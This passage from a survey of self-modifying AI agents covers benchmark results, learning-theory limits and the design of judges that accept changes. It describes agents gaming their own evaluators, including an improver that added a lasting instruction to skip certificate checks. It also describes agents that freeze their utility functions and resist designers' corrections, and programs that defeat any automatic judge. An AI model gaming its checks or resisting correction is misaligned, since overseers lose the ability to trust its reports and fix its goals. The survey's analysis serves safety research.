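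They compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. The two older systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, and the final test included the same 60 tasks. The table gives the average of three runs with a DeepSeek model:

| System | SWE-bench Pro, per cent solved | SWE-bench Verified, per cent solved | Polyglot, per cent solved |
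|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE came close to the older systems on SWE-bench Pro, which they had trained on, and beat them on the other two task sets, where they had made almost no progress. It took about 5 hours and $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro but again ahead on the other two. It also improved an established agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, so its gains don't depend on a poor starting point.

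The older systems made no progress outside SWE-bench Pro, whereas in the earlier result the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to Polyglot. That earlier search started from a much weaker agent, and some of its gains came from basic editing tools that help with any programming task. A better agent may have fewer such gains left, so more of the changes found by a score-guided search may help only on the tests used for scoring. Ren and colleagues' result for one variant of ELITE fits this explanation. The variant, which kept the best-scoring copy instead of combining changes, reached 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 per cent on Polyglot, though they ran it only once.

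Ren and colleagues didn't test ELITE with a fixed improver, so their results are mainly about how to choose changes. The choice can matter a lot. In the first round of one run, six of the seven copies solved between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3 per cent. Without the fixed checks, the final agents averaged 59.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3 on Polyglot, all below the starting agent's scores.

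## Whether a self-modifying learner can lose the ability to learn

When a change breaks an agent outright, as happened with one of ELITE's seven copies, the next test reveals it. Other damage is harder to notice, because a series of changes could each improve a system's results and still leave it less able to learn from new data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first circulated as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) worked out when this can happen. The tension is that an agent accepts a change because it raises utility now, but the same change may remove the conditions that make learning reliable.

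They distinguish five kinds of self-change, shown here with examples from a scheduler:

- *Algorithmic* changes affect how the system learns, such as a new value of *a*.
- *Representational* changes affect which rules it can express. A scheduler that forecasts from recent runs might add rules for cycles.
- *Architectural* changes affect how its parts connect, for example by sending all backups to a separate forecaster.
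- *Substrate* changes affect the machine and memory it runs on.
- *Metacognitive* changes affect how it selects and approves other changes.

For each kind, Wang and colleagues ask which rules the agent could end up using. A new architecture matters only because it changes which rules are available. Moving to another ordinary computer affects speed but not what the system can learn from a given amount of data, whereas moving to one with too little memory can limit what it can learn. Suppose the scheduler has to learn the file size above which jobs run long. This takes few examples, but a machine with only eight memory states can't distinguish more than eight cutoffs, however many examples it gets.

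### A guarantee for every distribution

A guarantee is *distribution-free* if the designer can state in advance how many examples are enough, whatever mix of cases the system meets. For every accuracy ε and every permitted chance of failure δ, there must be a number of examples *m* such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the learned rule ≤ error of the best rule in the set + ε

The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it can be any distribution.

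The number of examples needed depends on the *capacity* of the set of rules, usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The rules "long if the file is larger than *k*" have a capacity of 1, because they can label any single file either way but can't label the smaller of two files long and the larger one short. If the scheduler can use polynomials of degree *d* in the file size, the capacity is *d* + 1.

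With capacity *K*, the extra error is roughly √(*K*/*m*). For 10,000 examples:

| Capacity | Extra error allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last row excludes nothing.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have finite capacity. The first version of the paper required only that each reachable set of rules have a capacity below a common limit, and the 2026 version corrects this. The earlier condition is too weak because, for example, each set could contain one rule, with a set for every possible way of labelling the cases. Each set would then have a capacity of 0, but an agent that can choose among the sets could fit any labels.

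The proof has two directions:

- If the combined capacity is a finite number *K*, a standard theorem covers all the reachable rules at once. With *m* examples, every rule's measured error is very probably within about √(*K*/*m*) of its true error. It doesn't matter which changes the agent made along the way, because the rule it ends up with is among those covered.
- If the combined capacity is infinite, then for any *m* there are 2*m* cases that the reachable rules can label in every way. Suppose each case is equally likely to come up. After *m* examples the agent has seen at most half of them. By the no-free-lunch argument, any method gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average over all possible labellings, which is at least a quarter of the total. So for some labelling the expected error is at least 25 per cent, even though one of the reachable rules is perfect. This is true for every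 *m*, so no number of examples is enough.

The second direction rules out a uniform guarantee for an agent with unlimited reach, though such an agent may still be able to learn. If it can reach polynomials of every degree, no single number of examples is always enough, but it can have a separate guarantee for each degree. This method, called *structural risk minimisation*, favours simple rules and needs more data only when the best rule is complicated.

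Wang and colleagues prove that some agents would expand their capacity without limit, but they assume that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity and that some available change always raises capacity without worsening the fit. The result is unsurprising given the bonus. An agent rewarded only for fitting its data would stop sooner. With 150 files of different sizes, a polynomial of degree 149 can label every one correctly, so a higher degree brings no benefit. But the capacity is then 150, and √(150/150) is 1, so the guarantee is already useless. So although the bonus is unrealistic, an agent can lose any useful guarantee without it.

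### The two-gate rule

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept a change only if it passes two gates:

1. The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between a rule's measured and true error, and τ is a margin that the designer chooses.
2. Every rule that the changed system can express belongs to a family with a capacity of at most *K*. The designer fixes this family before looking at the validation data.

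The 2ε allows for the old rule looking worse than it is and the new one looking better. Each accepted change therefore very probably lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the system can accept at most ten changes. This assumes the system can't weaken the gates.

The rule is very strict. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 0.1, ignoring constants, so the error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. Few of the improvements developers make are that large. With a million examples, the error has to fall by more than 2 points.

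Most of this strictness comes from using the same validation data for every change. A designer who collects 10,000 fresh examples for each change doesn't need a capacity limit to tell whether it helped. A standard inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the measured errors of the old and new rules are then both within 1.5 percentage points of their true errors. A measured fall of 3 points is therefore good evidence of an improvement, however large the system has become. But every proposed change uses up new data.

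The earlier version of the paper also describes two small simulations. One raised the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. It compared the two-gate rule with policies such as accepting every increase that didn't worsen the training error. This is a weak test of self-modification because the settings left room for about one accepted change. Even with a constant of 0.10 in the formula for ε, the rule required the validation error to fall by about 15 points. The simulation flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random, so no model could have a true error below 35 per cent, which is only 15 points better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

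The other simulation kept the set of rules fixed and compared training for 50,000 steps with stopping once the step sizes added up to 2.5. At the initial step size of 0.01, that takes 250 steps. Stopping early is a common way to avoid fitting noise, so both simulations are mainly about ordinary overfitting. The 2026 version relies only on the theorems.

### Networks that learn without the guarantee

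Large neural networks are the main difficulty for the view that a capacity limit is necessary. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and others trained image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, also did well on new photographs. A network with a capacity of a million would have an error term of √(1,000,000/50,000), or about 4.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Capacity was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the networks generalised only with correct labels.

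Wang and colleagues accept that deep learning often works far better than such limits suggest, thanks to suitable biases and favourable data. But they argue that a self-modifying system can keep adding capacity, and that nothing guarantees these conditions will last. They are right about the lack of a guarantee, but a coding agent that can write programs of any length has unlimited capacity before it first modifies itself, so it has no distribution-free guarantee to lose.

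The result is more useful for small systems, where a designer can enforce a limit simply by counting bits. If everything that a system can change fits into 100 bits, it can reach at most 2^100 different rules, and a set of that size has a capacity of at most 100. This limit holds even when several parts change at once. Wang and colleagues regard finding capacity measures that hold for such combined changes as the main practical problem. Counting bits solves it for a scheduler with a few adjustable settings but is far too crude for a neural network.

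For larger systems, the result is still a good reason not to trust a series of gains on the same test. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this warning to safety training. It argues that a finite set of corrections may stop generalising if an agent's changes to itself expand its abilities without limit. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the same biases that let large networks learn at all.

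### Agents that choose perfectly

Wang and colleagues' agents lose the guarantee because they judge changes by limited evidence. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that an agent that foresees the effects of every change can still have this problem, depending on how it values the future.

In their model, every action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other chooses either the agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function for the next step. The agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step, where γ is less than 1. It can make any change at any time. Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the changes themselves, so it gets no direct reward or penalty for modifying itself.

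Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it values the future | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | Uses it, since every future then looks perfect |
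| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its policy won't change | Is indifferent, and might use it by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for the change in its policy | Leaves it alone, since it would win fewer games afterwards |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. This is because adopting a policy that would do worse in some situation that could arise has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, and an optimal agent doesn't choose options of lower value. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance follows almost directly from its definition. The theorem is still useful because it removes the need to penalise self-modification. Such a penalty would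 also discourage harmless changes, such as making the program faster.

A realistic agent can nevertheless stop learning. If it explores by trying actions it currently believes are worse than the best one, exploring lowers its expected utility, so it may modify itself to stop. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may prefer to freeze the present one. It will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in that function. Each change is rational given the agent's present beliefs and utility function. A designer who wants the agent to keep learning therefore has to make learning worthwhile by the agent's own standards, or prevent the agent from modifying the part that learns.

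### Agents that choose almost perfectly

No real agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but allowed small errors. An *ε-optimiser* picks an option whose total discounted value is within ε of the best. They proved that if a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the start, its expected loss from step *t* onwards, measured from that step, can be as large as roughly

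the smaller of ε/γ^(*t* − 1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The second quantity is the most that any agent could lose. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, it is 10, and the limits are:

| Step | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The short proof relies on discounting. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins at step 67 is discounted by a factor of more than 1,000, so it counts as less than 0.01 at step 1. An agent allowed errors of up to 0.01 can therefore create a chain of successors that act well for 66 steps and then badly forever. Better optimisation only delays the bad behaviour. Making the allowed error ε ten times smaller delays it by about 22 steps when γ is 0.9, and by about 229 when γ is 0.99.

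Other imperfections do less harm over time. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. In the example, it can lose up to 0.2, but this limit stays the same at every step. The agent pursues a slightly wrong goal, but it has no reason to adopt a policy that pursues that goal badly. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for inaccurate beliefs and for discounting too steeply.

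This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which covers the case where ε is zero, but it shows that their conclusion is fragile, at least in the worst case. An agent that can't modify itself could also act well for 66 steps and then badly, if its policy had to be nearly optimal only when judged from the start. The two kinds of agent differ if the fixed agent chooses nearly optimally in every situation it meets. Self-modification is then dangerous because a self-modifying agent can discard the procedure that would have continued to choose well.

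Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited power to self-modify and nobody outside who can correct the agent, and they don't claim that real agents would deteriorate this fast. The loss wouldn't matter if people cared about the future as little as the discounting implies, but designers often use discounting only because it makes planning easier, and then the loss is real. One remedy would be regular checks by someone who counts later results in full. The success-story algorithm also helps somewhat, because it compares reward rates without discounting and can undo a change when the results turn bad, provided the system can still carry out the check.

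### When improvement runs out

A designer might respond to these dangers by limiting which changes a system can reach. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine the disadvantage, which is that improvement must eventually run out. Their main theorem concerns a system that raises its expected quality score in every round of revision. If the score can't exceed a limit *B*, then

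total of all gains ≤ *B* − starting score

A system that starts at 0.4 on a scale up to 1 can gain at most 0.6, so it can gain 0.1 no more than six times. Over an endless series of rounds, its gains must shrink towards zero. To keep gaining at least a fixed amount per round, it would need a score with no upper limit and a set of reachable changes that keeps growing.

The set can grow even if nobody retrains the language model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a script for testing parts of a program in isolation. In later rounds, it can use the script to make changes that it previously couldn't check. They assume that the model still limits what any such tools can achieve. If so, freezing the model limits progress but doesn't guarantee that progress toward that limit is steady. They conclude that safety audits should track changes to an agent's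 tools and instructions as well as to its model.

The mathematics is correct and has been checked with the proof checker Lean, but the result depends on the score having a ceiling, not on the set of changes being fixed. A programming language has a fixed set of instructions and still allows endlessly many programs. Any system's score levels off on a test that ends at 100 per cent, even if its abilities are growing faster than ever.

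Their data don't establish the cause either. Gains shrank with each round on 55 real software problems, but the remaining problems were also harder. The amount of code changed per step fell over 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, but it fell the same way in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had such tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping a model fixed while adding tools one at a time, which would be a better test, but they haven't run it.

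Together with the capacity theorem, this result presents the designer with a choice. If the reachable rules have a fixed limit, learning has a guarantee but improvement eventually stops. If they have no limit, improvement may continue but the uniform guarantee disappears. A compromise is to raise the limit as data arrive, which Wang and colleagues allow. If capacity grows with the square root of the number of examples, the system can express more and more while the error term continues to fall:

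| Examples | Capacity allowed | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

### Why upper levels should move more slowly

In this compromise, the set of rules grows more slowly than the evidence for choosing among them. Speed also matters when two levels learn at the same time, because each changes the conditions in which the other learns.

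Suppose one loop in a scheduler forecasts how many minutes jobs will take, and a loop above it sets how many jobs run at once. Jobs slow each other down, so with *n* jobs running, each takes *n*/2 minutes. The lower loop uses the latest run length as its next forecast. The upper loop aims for 100 jobs minus 2 for every minute of the forecast. Both would be content with 50 jobs and a forecast of 25 minutes. The table starts with 80 jobs and compares an upper loop that goes straight to its target with one that moves a tenth of the way each round:

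| Round | Jobs and forecast, fast upper loop | Jobs and forecast, slow upper loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 jobs, 25 minutes | 80 jobs, 25 minutes |
| 1 | 50, 40 | 77, 40 |
| 2 | 20, 25 | 71, 39 |
| 3 | 50, 10 | 66, 36 |
| 4 | 80, 25 | 63, 33 |
| 10 | 20, 25 | 53, 27 |

When the upper loop is fast, the two loops keep changing in response to each other forever. Each adjusts correctly to the other's state one round earlier, but that state has since changed. A slow upper loop changes so little per round that the forecasts stay nearly up to date, and both loops settle.

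Halving the speed of both loops would also end the chase here, but equal speeds don't always work. Take a lower setting *x* and an upper setting *y* that change each round as follows:

change in *x* = *s* × (2*y* − *x*)

change in *y* = *r* × (2*y* − 2*x*)

Left alone, *y* would keep moving away from zero, and only *x* can pull it back. If *r* and *s* are equal, both settings move further and further from zero, however small the steps. If the steps are small and *r* is less than half of *s*, both settle at zero. When *r* is much smaller than *s*, the lower loop keeps *x* close to 2*y*, so the change in *y* is about −2*ry*, which is always towards zero.

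This arrangement is known as *two-timescale learning*. In a standard 1997 analysis by the mathematician Vivek Borkar, the upper loop's step size becomes vanishingly small compared with the lower one's. The upper setting is then nearly constant while the lower loop learns, and the lower loop has nearly settled before the upper setting changes much. A self-modifying system needs something similar if it judges a new way of learning by its results, since those results mean little until the lower level has had time to use it. The self-modifying version of the success-story learner partly solved this problem by learning to lengthen its own evaluations.

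The delay grows quickly with the number of levels. If each level moves a tenth as fast as the one below and level 1 takes an hour to settle, level 4 takes about six weeks, and the jobs may have changed by then.

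## Whether the judge of changes must stay fixed

The judge that accepts or rejects a system's changes affects every part of the system, so by the argument about speed it should change more slowly than any other part. Many designers go further and don't let the system change the judge at all.

Suppose the scheduler could rewrite the code that measures its forecast errors. In the opening example, with *a* at 1/2, its seven forecasts were wrong by 4, 4, 0, 2, 8, 4 and 2 units, an average of 3.4. If the scheduler stops counting jobs longer than 10 units, the average falls to 2.5, although the forecasts haven't changed. A judge that compares these averages would accept the change. The two-gate rule avoids this problem only under the assumption that the system can't weaken its gates.

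### A slow test behind the fast ones

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a general case for a fixed judge in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. If a business's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions of decisions, and nobody could tell which hire or advertisement was the mistake. Real firms therefore rely on quicker measures, such as the number of daily users. These can mislead, because a firm can gain users while losing money on each of them. But a firm that follows a bad measure for long enough goes bankrupt, even if its own reports look good.

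Gwern finds the same arrangement in a 2018 project by Max Jaderberg and others at DeepMind, who trained 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag:

1. During a match, each agent learns from points for events such as capturing a flag. It has its own internal weights for how much each event is worth.
2. After a set of matches, an outer process compares the agents by how often they win.
3. The outer process replaces weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations include the internal weights and the settings of the learning procedure.

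Points arrive often enough to learn from, but an agent could collect many of them while its team loses. The third step removes agents whose internal weights lead them to do this. The agents' objectives can change a great deal because the test of winning stays fixed.

Gwern gives the example of people who can't feel pain, often because of leprosy or diabetes. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that would warn them of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the developers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Ordinary pain works better because people can act in spite of it but can't turn it off. This is good evidence that a judge should be out of reach of whatever it judges, but not that nobody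 should be able to change it. Brand's team, for example, would surely have wanted to adjust a faulty sensor.

This kind of backstop is also slow and wasteful. Gwern notes that a large company can take decades to fail, and that a monopoly or favourable regulation can keep an inefficient one going. The backstop works by eliminating failures, so it needs many competitors and a tolerance for losing some of them, and an operator with a single scheduler has neither.

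### A fixed cost inside the agent

Yann LeCun, who later co-wrote the System M proposal, put the fixed judge inside the agent. In the design that LeCun (2022) presented, a cost module calculates how bad the agent's situation is. It has two parts:

- The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and never learns. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it measures immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule.
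- The *critic* is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

The agent looks for actions that keep the total cost low over the long run. If the critic wrongly predicts that a route is safe and the robot hits a wall, the intrinsic cost rises and the critic learns from its error. The critic can't change the intrinsic cost itself. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour wouldn't collapse or drift towards bad behaviour, and he ruled out changes from outside as well.

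Unlike bankruptcy, which takes years, this judge responds at once, but a designer has to write it as a formula. Anything the designer leaves out stays out for as long as the agent runs, unless the critic happens to make up for it. The judge's inputs are another weak point. In LeCun's slides, the intrinsic cost is a function of the agent's estimate of the state of the world, and learned parts of the agent produce that estimate. A scheduler might have a permanent rule that urgent jobs never wait more than a second, but learn which jobs count as urgent. If it starts classifying fewer jobs as urgent, the unchanged rule will permit more delays.

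### A program that defeats every automatic judge

Even a perfectly protected judge can make mistakes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, asked whether any automatic judge could be right about every proposed change. Such a judge would always halt with a yes or a no, and it would have two properties:

- It would be *sound*, meaning that every change it accepts is a real improvement.
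- It would be *complete*, meaning that it accepts every real improvement.

They chose a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proof constructs a replacement, Q, that works as follows:

1. Q runs the judge on the proposal to replace the current program with Q.
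2. If the judge accepts, Q outputs 0.
3. If the judge rejects, Q outputs 1.

If the judge accepts Q, then Q scores 0 and is no better than the current program, so the judge isn't sound. If the judge rejects Q, then Q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the judge isn't complete. Q needs its own source code for the first step, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The judge always halts, so Q always gets an answer.

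Moser and colleagues accept that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one behaves better than the other. Their version also shows how to construct a candidate that the judge gets wrong, by having the candidate run the judge and do the opposite of what the verdict implies. It covers an easier task too, in which the judge only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. Suppose the list contains only copies of the current program and one candidate that outputs 0 if the judge picks it and 1 otherwise. If the judge picks that candidate, it has picked something no better than the current program, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

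A judge that rejects every change is sound, since it never wrongly accepts one, and a judge that accepts every change is complete, since it never misses an improvement. A judge that requires a proof, as the Gödel machine does, can be sound and still useful, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements. In these cases, proving that the new program is better requires proving that the present one will never output 1, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever without outputting 1.

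These results apply to both fixed and changing judges. A judge that revises itself after every decision is still in some definite state when the next proposal arrives, and one can construct a Q for that state. Revising the judge changes which program defeats it, but some program always will. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support either side. It does imply that a fixed judge has fixed blind spots, which an improver may find after seeing enough verdicts.

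### Randomness, secrecy and human judges

Letting the judge toss coins, so that Q can't compute the verdict in advance, doesn't help if the judge must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. The judge halts however the coins fall, so for any one proposal it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses. A second program could run through all of them, work out the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one-half. The random judge accepts each good change at least two-thirds of the time and each bad one at most one-third of the time, so the second program would accept every good change and reject every bad one. It would be a sound and complete judge with no randomness, which is impossible.

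Hiding the judge's code does help in practice, because an improver that can't read it can't easily write Q. But Q still exists, and the improver can learn to predict verdicts from past acceptances and rejections or from a reviewer's comments. So secrecy protects against some improvers for some time, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

The theorems don't cover a judge that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. That seems sensible, but their result provides no evidence that people judge changes more accurately. A human reviewer can also fail to foresee what a long program will do.

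### What a time limit restores

A judge can be both sound and complete if the score depends only on what a program does within a set time. Suppose each program gets one minute and the improver can submit ten candidates. The judge runs the current program and all ten candidates, which takes at most 11 minutes, and picks the first candidate that does better than the current program. Q is no longer a problem, because it would have to finish running the judge within its own minute, and the judge may spend a full minute just on running Q. Q runs out of time and scores 0.

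Moser and colleagues prove that this works for any limits that the judge can calculate in advance, provided there is also a limit on the time for producing each candidate. The guarantee is only about the score within the limit, though, and their last result shows how far that can drift from the true score. Suppose a program has ten tasks, and the true score is the number it eventually gets right. The test counts only the ones it gets right within a minute. Each change makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task:

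| Changes accepted | Right within a minute (tested score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The judge here is fixed, nobody tampers with it, and it applies its own standard correctly. It still accepts five changes in a row that each make the program worse. The candidates don't have to run the judge or exploit it, because the test doesn't measure what they damage.

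Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. If the slow tasks take a little over a minute, a two-minute test would show that the score had fallen from 10 to 5. This is much like Gwern's backstop, with a slower and more realistic test behind a fast one. The same problem could still occur with tasks that take more than two minutes. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when an improver adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

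### Rules inside a program that can rewrite itself

A designer might write a safety rule into the program itself, along with a judge that rejects any change to the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that this can't guarantee the rule will last. Their result, which they published in July, is a corollary of a theorem about programs that meet these conditions:

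- The program can recover its complete source code and find where each part begins and ends.
- It can edit every part, including its improver and its judge.
- Each version writes the source code of the next one, which then runs in its place.
- It tests itself by simulation for a limited number of steps, and its improver and judge always halt.

According to the theorem, a finite series of changes can turn such a program into any other program, with every version before the last still able to modify itself. For example, the program can replace the code that makes the changes by first storing the new code as data, then handing control to it, and finally overwriting the old code. Some series of changes therefore removes the safety rule. The judge's veto can't reliably prevent this, because the judge is also part of the source code and an earlier change can replace it. An unconditional limit must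 therefore lie outside what the program can write to, for example in hardware, in the software that runs the program or in an institution.

The corollary shows that nothing in the program's structure protects the rule, but it doesn't show that the program will remove the rule. To reach a chosen program, the proof uses an improver designed to get there and a judge that accepts everything. A program would never take that route if its initial judge rejected every change to the rule or to the judge itself. The perfectly rational agents that Everitt and colleagues studied preserve their original goals without any outside barrier. But Tětek and colleagues showed that small errors of choice can eventually undo this, which is the reason not to rely on it.

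Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models meet their conditions. An agent may be able to edit the code around a model, but it typically can't read or change the whole model. They call human and institutional oversight the only outside boundary available now. But their corollary is less restrictive, since a test script on a computer that the program can't write to would also qualify.

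An outside boundary stops a program from altering the judge, but the program can still exploit the judge, as Q does without changing any of its code.

### The case for correcting every level

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) argues for the opposite approach, starting from how children learn language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, and no list of rules or collection of texts fully defines correct usage. Native speakers can't state all the rules, and their judgements are sometimes wrong. Children still learn to speak well, and some become better speakers than their teachers.

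Demski concludes that, for machines, no kind of feedback deserves complete trust and people cannot perfectly define the system's aim at any level. An imperfect aim is dangerous in a powerful system, because a measure that is optimised hard tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Designers can let the system learn the aim, but then they have to specify what counts as learning it well. They will get that standard slightly wrong too, and if it is the fixed judge at the top, its errors will be permanent.

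Demski therefore wants a system that treats feedback as uncertain at every level and can reinterpret it later. Suppose an administrator often complains that the scheduler's forecasts are too low. The scheduler raises all of them, then learns that the complaints were only about urgent jobs. It should now reinterpret the old complaints. He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, including how it handles criticism.

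His proposal builds on the *quantilizer*, a method that deliberately optimises less than it could. Suppose a source that people consider fairly safe produces 1,000 plans, one of which would be a disaster. A program that always takes the plan with the highest estimated value will choose the disastrous one if it overestimates that plan enough to rank it first. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

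The quantilizer needs a value function, a safe source and a percentage, and any of these could be wrong. Demski's system learns all three in the same way:

1. The system works with packages. Each contains an answer to the task, a value function, a safe source of further packages and a percentage.
2. It draws three packages at random and takes the value function from one, the safe source from another and the percentage from the third.
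3. It uses these to choose a new package by quantilizing.
4. It repeats this with the new packages until the mix of packages stops changing, and then uses the answer from one of them.

Once the mix is stable, adding another level would not change it, so a single process replaces the endless series of levels. The final mix depends on the starting mix. People guide the system by giving feedback about any part of a package, which changes the system's beliefs about which starting mix is right.

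Demski identifies two main problems with this. The first is that the rule that turns feedback into new beliefs is fixed, which makes it the kind of judge he wanted to avoid. If the system learns a better way to interpret complaints, its response to the next complaint doesn't directly change. The second is that a harmful package in the starting mix could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle flaws, and then disappear. Feedback on the final mix would no longer reach the package that caused the trouble. He suggests considering only mixes that are already stable, but doesn't know how to find them without running packages that may be harmful.

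The method would also take an enormous amount of computing, and it relies on people to give good feedback about very abstract levels, where they easily miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. So Demski has a strong argument that someone should be able to correct the judge, but no working design for a system that corrects it without help. A judge that is roughly right and open to correction could be enough for many purposes.

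### Judges outside the loop

The robot experiment described at the start provides evidence for both sides. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* used an independent evaluator, made up of task types that the improvement procedure could not read, train on or modify. With its starting instructions, the agent completed 42 of 99 evaluation trials. The improvement procedure kept a change only if it passed a set of checks and did better on separate validation tasks. Each of five runs of the procedure raised the number of completed trials by between 18 and 42.

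The researchers also ran a simpler procedure that kept every new set of lessons. In the third round, its training success rate kept rising while its score on the independent evaluator halved. Without that evaluator, the researchers would have seen only the rising training score. The procedure had begun to write rules for particular training tasks, and after four rounds it completed only 24 of the 99 trials. It lacked several other safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

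The evaluator was also useful when the system rewrote its own method for proposing rules. The internal judge promoted one new method after it scored 112 out of 144, against 83 for the original. But the original had scored 117 in an earlier attempt, so the 83 may have been bad luck. In fresh runs on the independent tasks, the new method scored 229 out of 297, against 166 for the original. With only three runs of each method, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

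Demski's complaint about fixed judges also applies to this experiment. One of the fixed checks required the agent to cite a measurement from the robot's tools for each fact it recorded about the robot. This kept out guesses, but it also kept the agent from recording a hazard. Part of one finger extended 12 millimetres below the lowest point the tools reported, and the agent couldn't measure the gap. The robot hit the table in seven trials on the independent tasks, each time with this finger and while using an improved set of instructions. With the original instructions, the robot never hit the table on these tasks, but the agent also attempted fewer grasps because it more often used up its limited number of requests to the language model. The researchers concluded that the software controlling the arm should enforce the clearance.

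The researchers had already revised a judge once. In the first attempt at improving the method, the system filled it with operating instructions for its particular robot. The researchers then added a check that the method must make sense for any robot, and that check was in place for the later promotion. So the system could not change the judge during a run, but people corrected it between runs. This arrangement meets most of Demski's objection without giving the system control over its own tests.

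Correcting a faulty judge doesn't always undo the damage it has caused. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Roesner and Kohno ran on Hyperagents, in which the agents could not edit the evaluator. Some of the test tasks used security certificates that fail the normal check of a website's identity, so the improver added a lasting instruction to skip the check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds with clean tests. People who find a fault in a judge may therefore need to re-examine the changes it has already accepted, or return to a version of the system from before the fault.

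There is less evidence about judges that evolve along with the system. Pu and colleagues report that the scores used to accept changes can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls. They warn that if a system also revises its criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the score measures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention, lets evaluators and agents evolve together but divides the process into periods to keep the scores stable.

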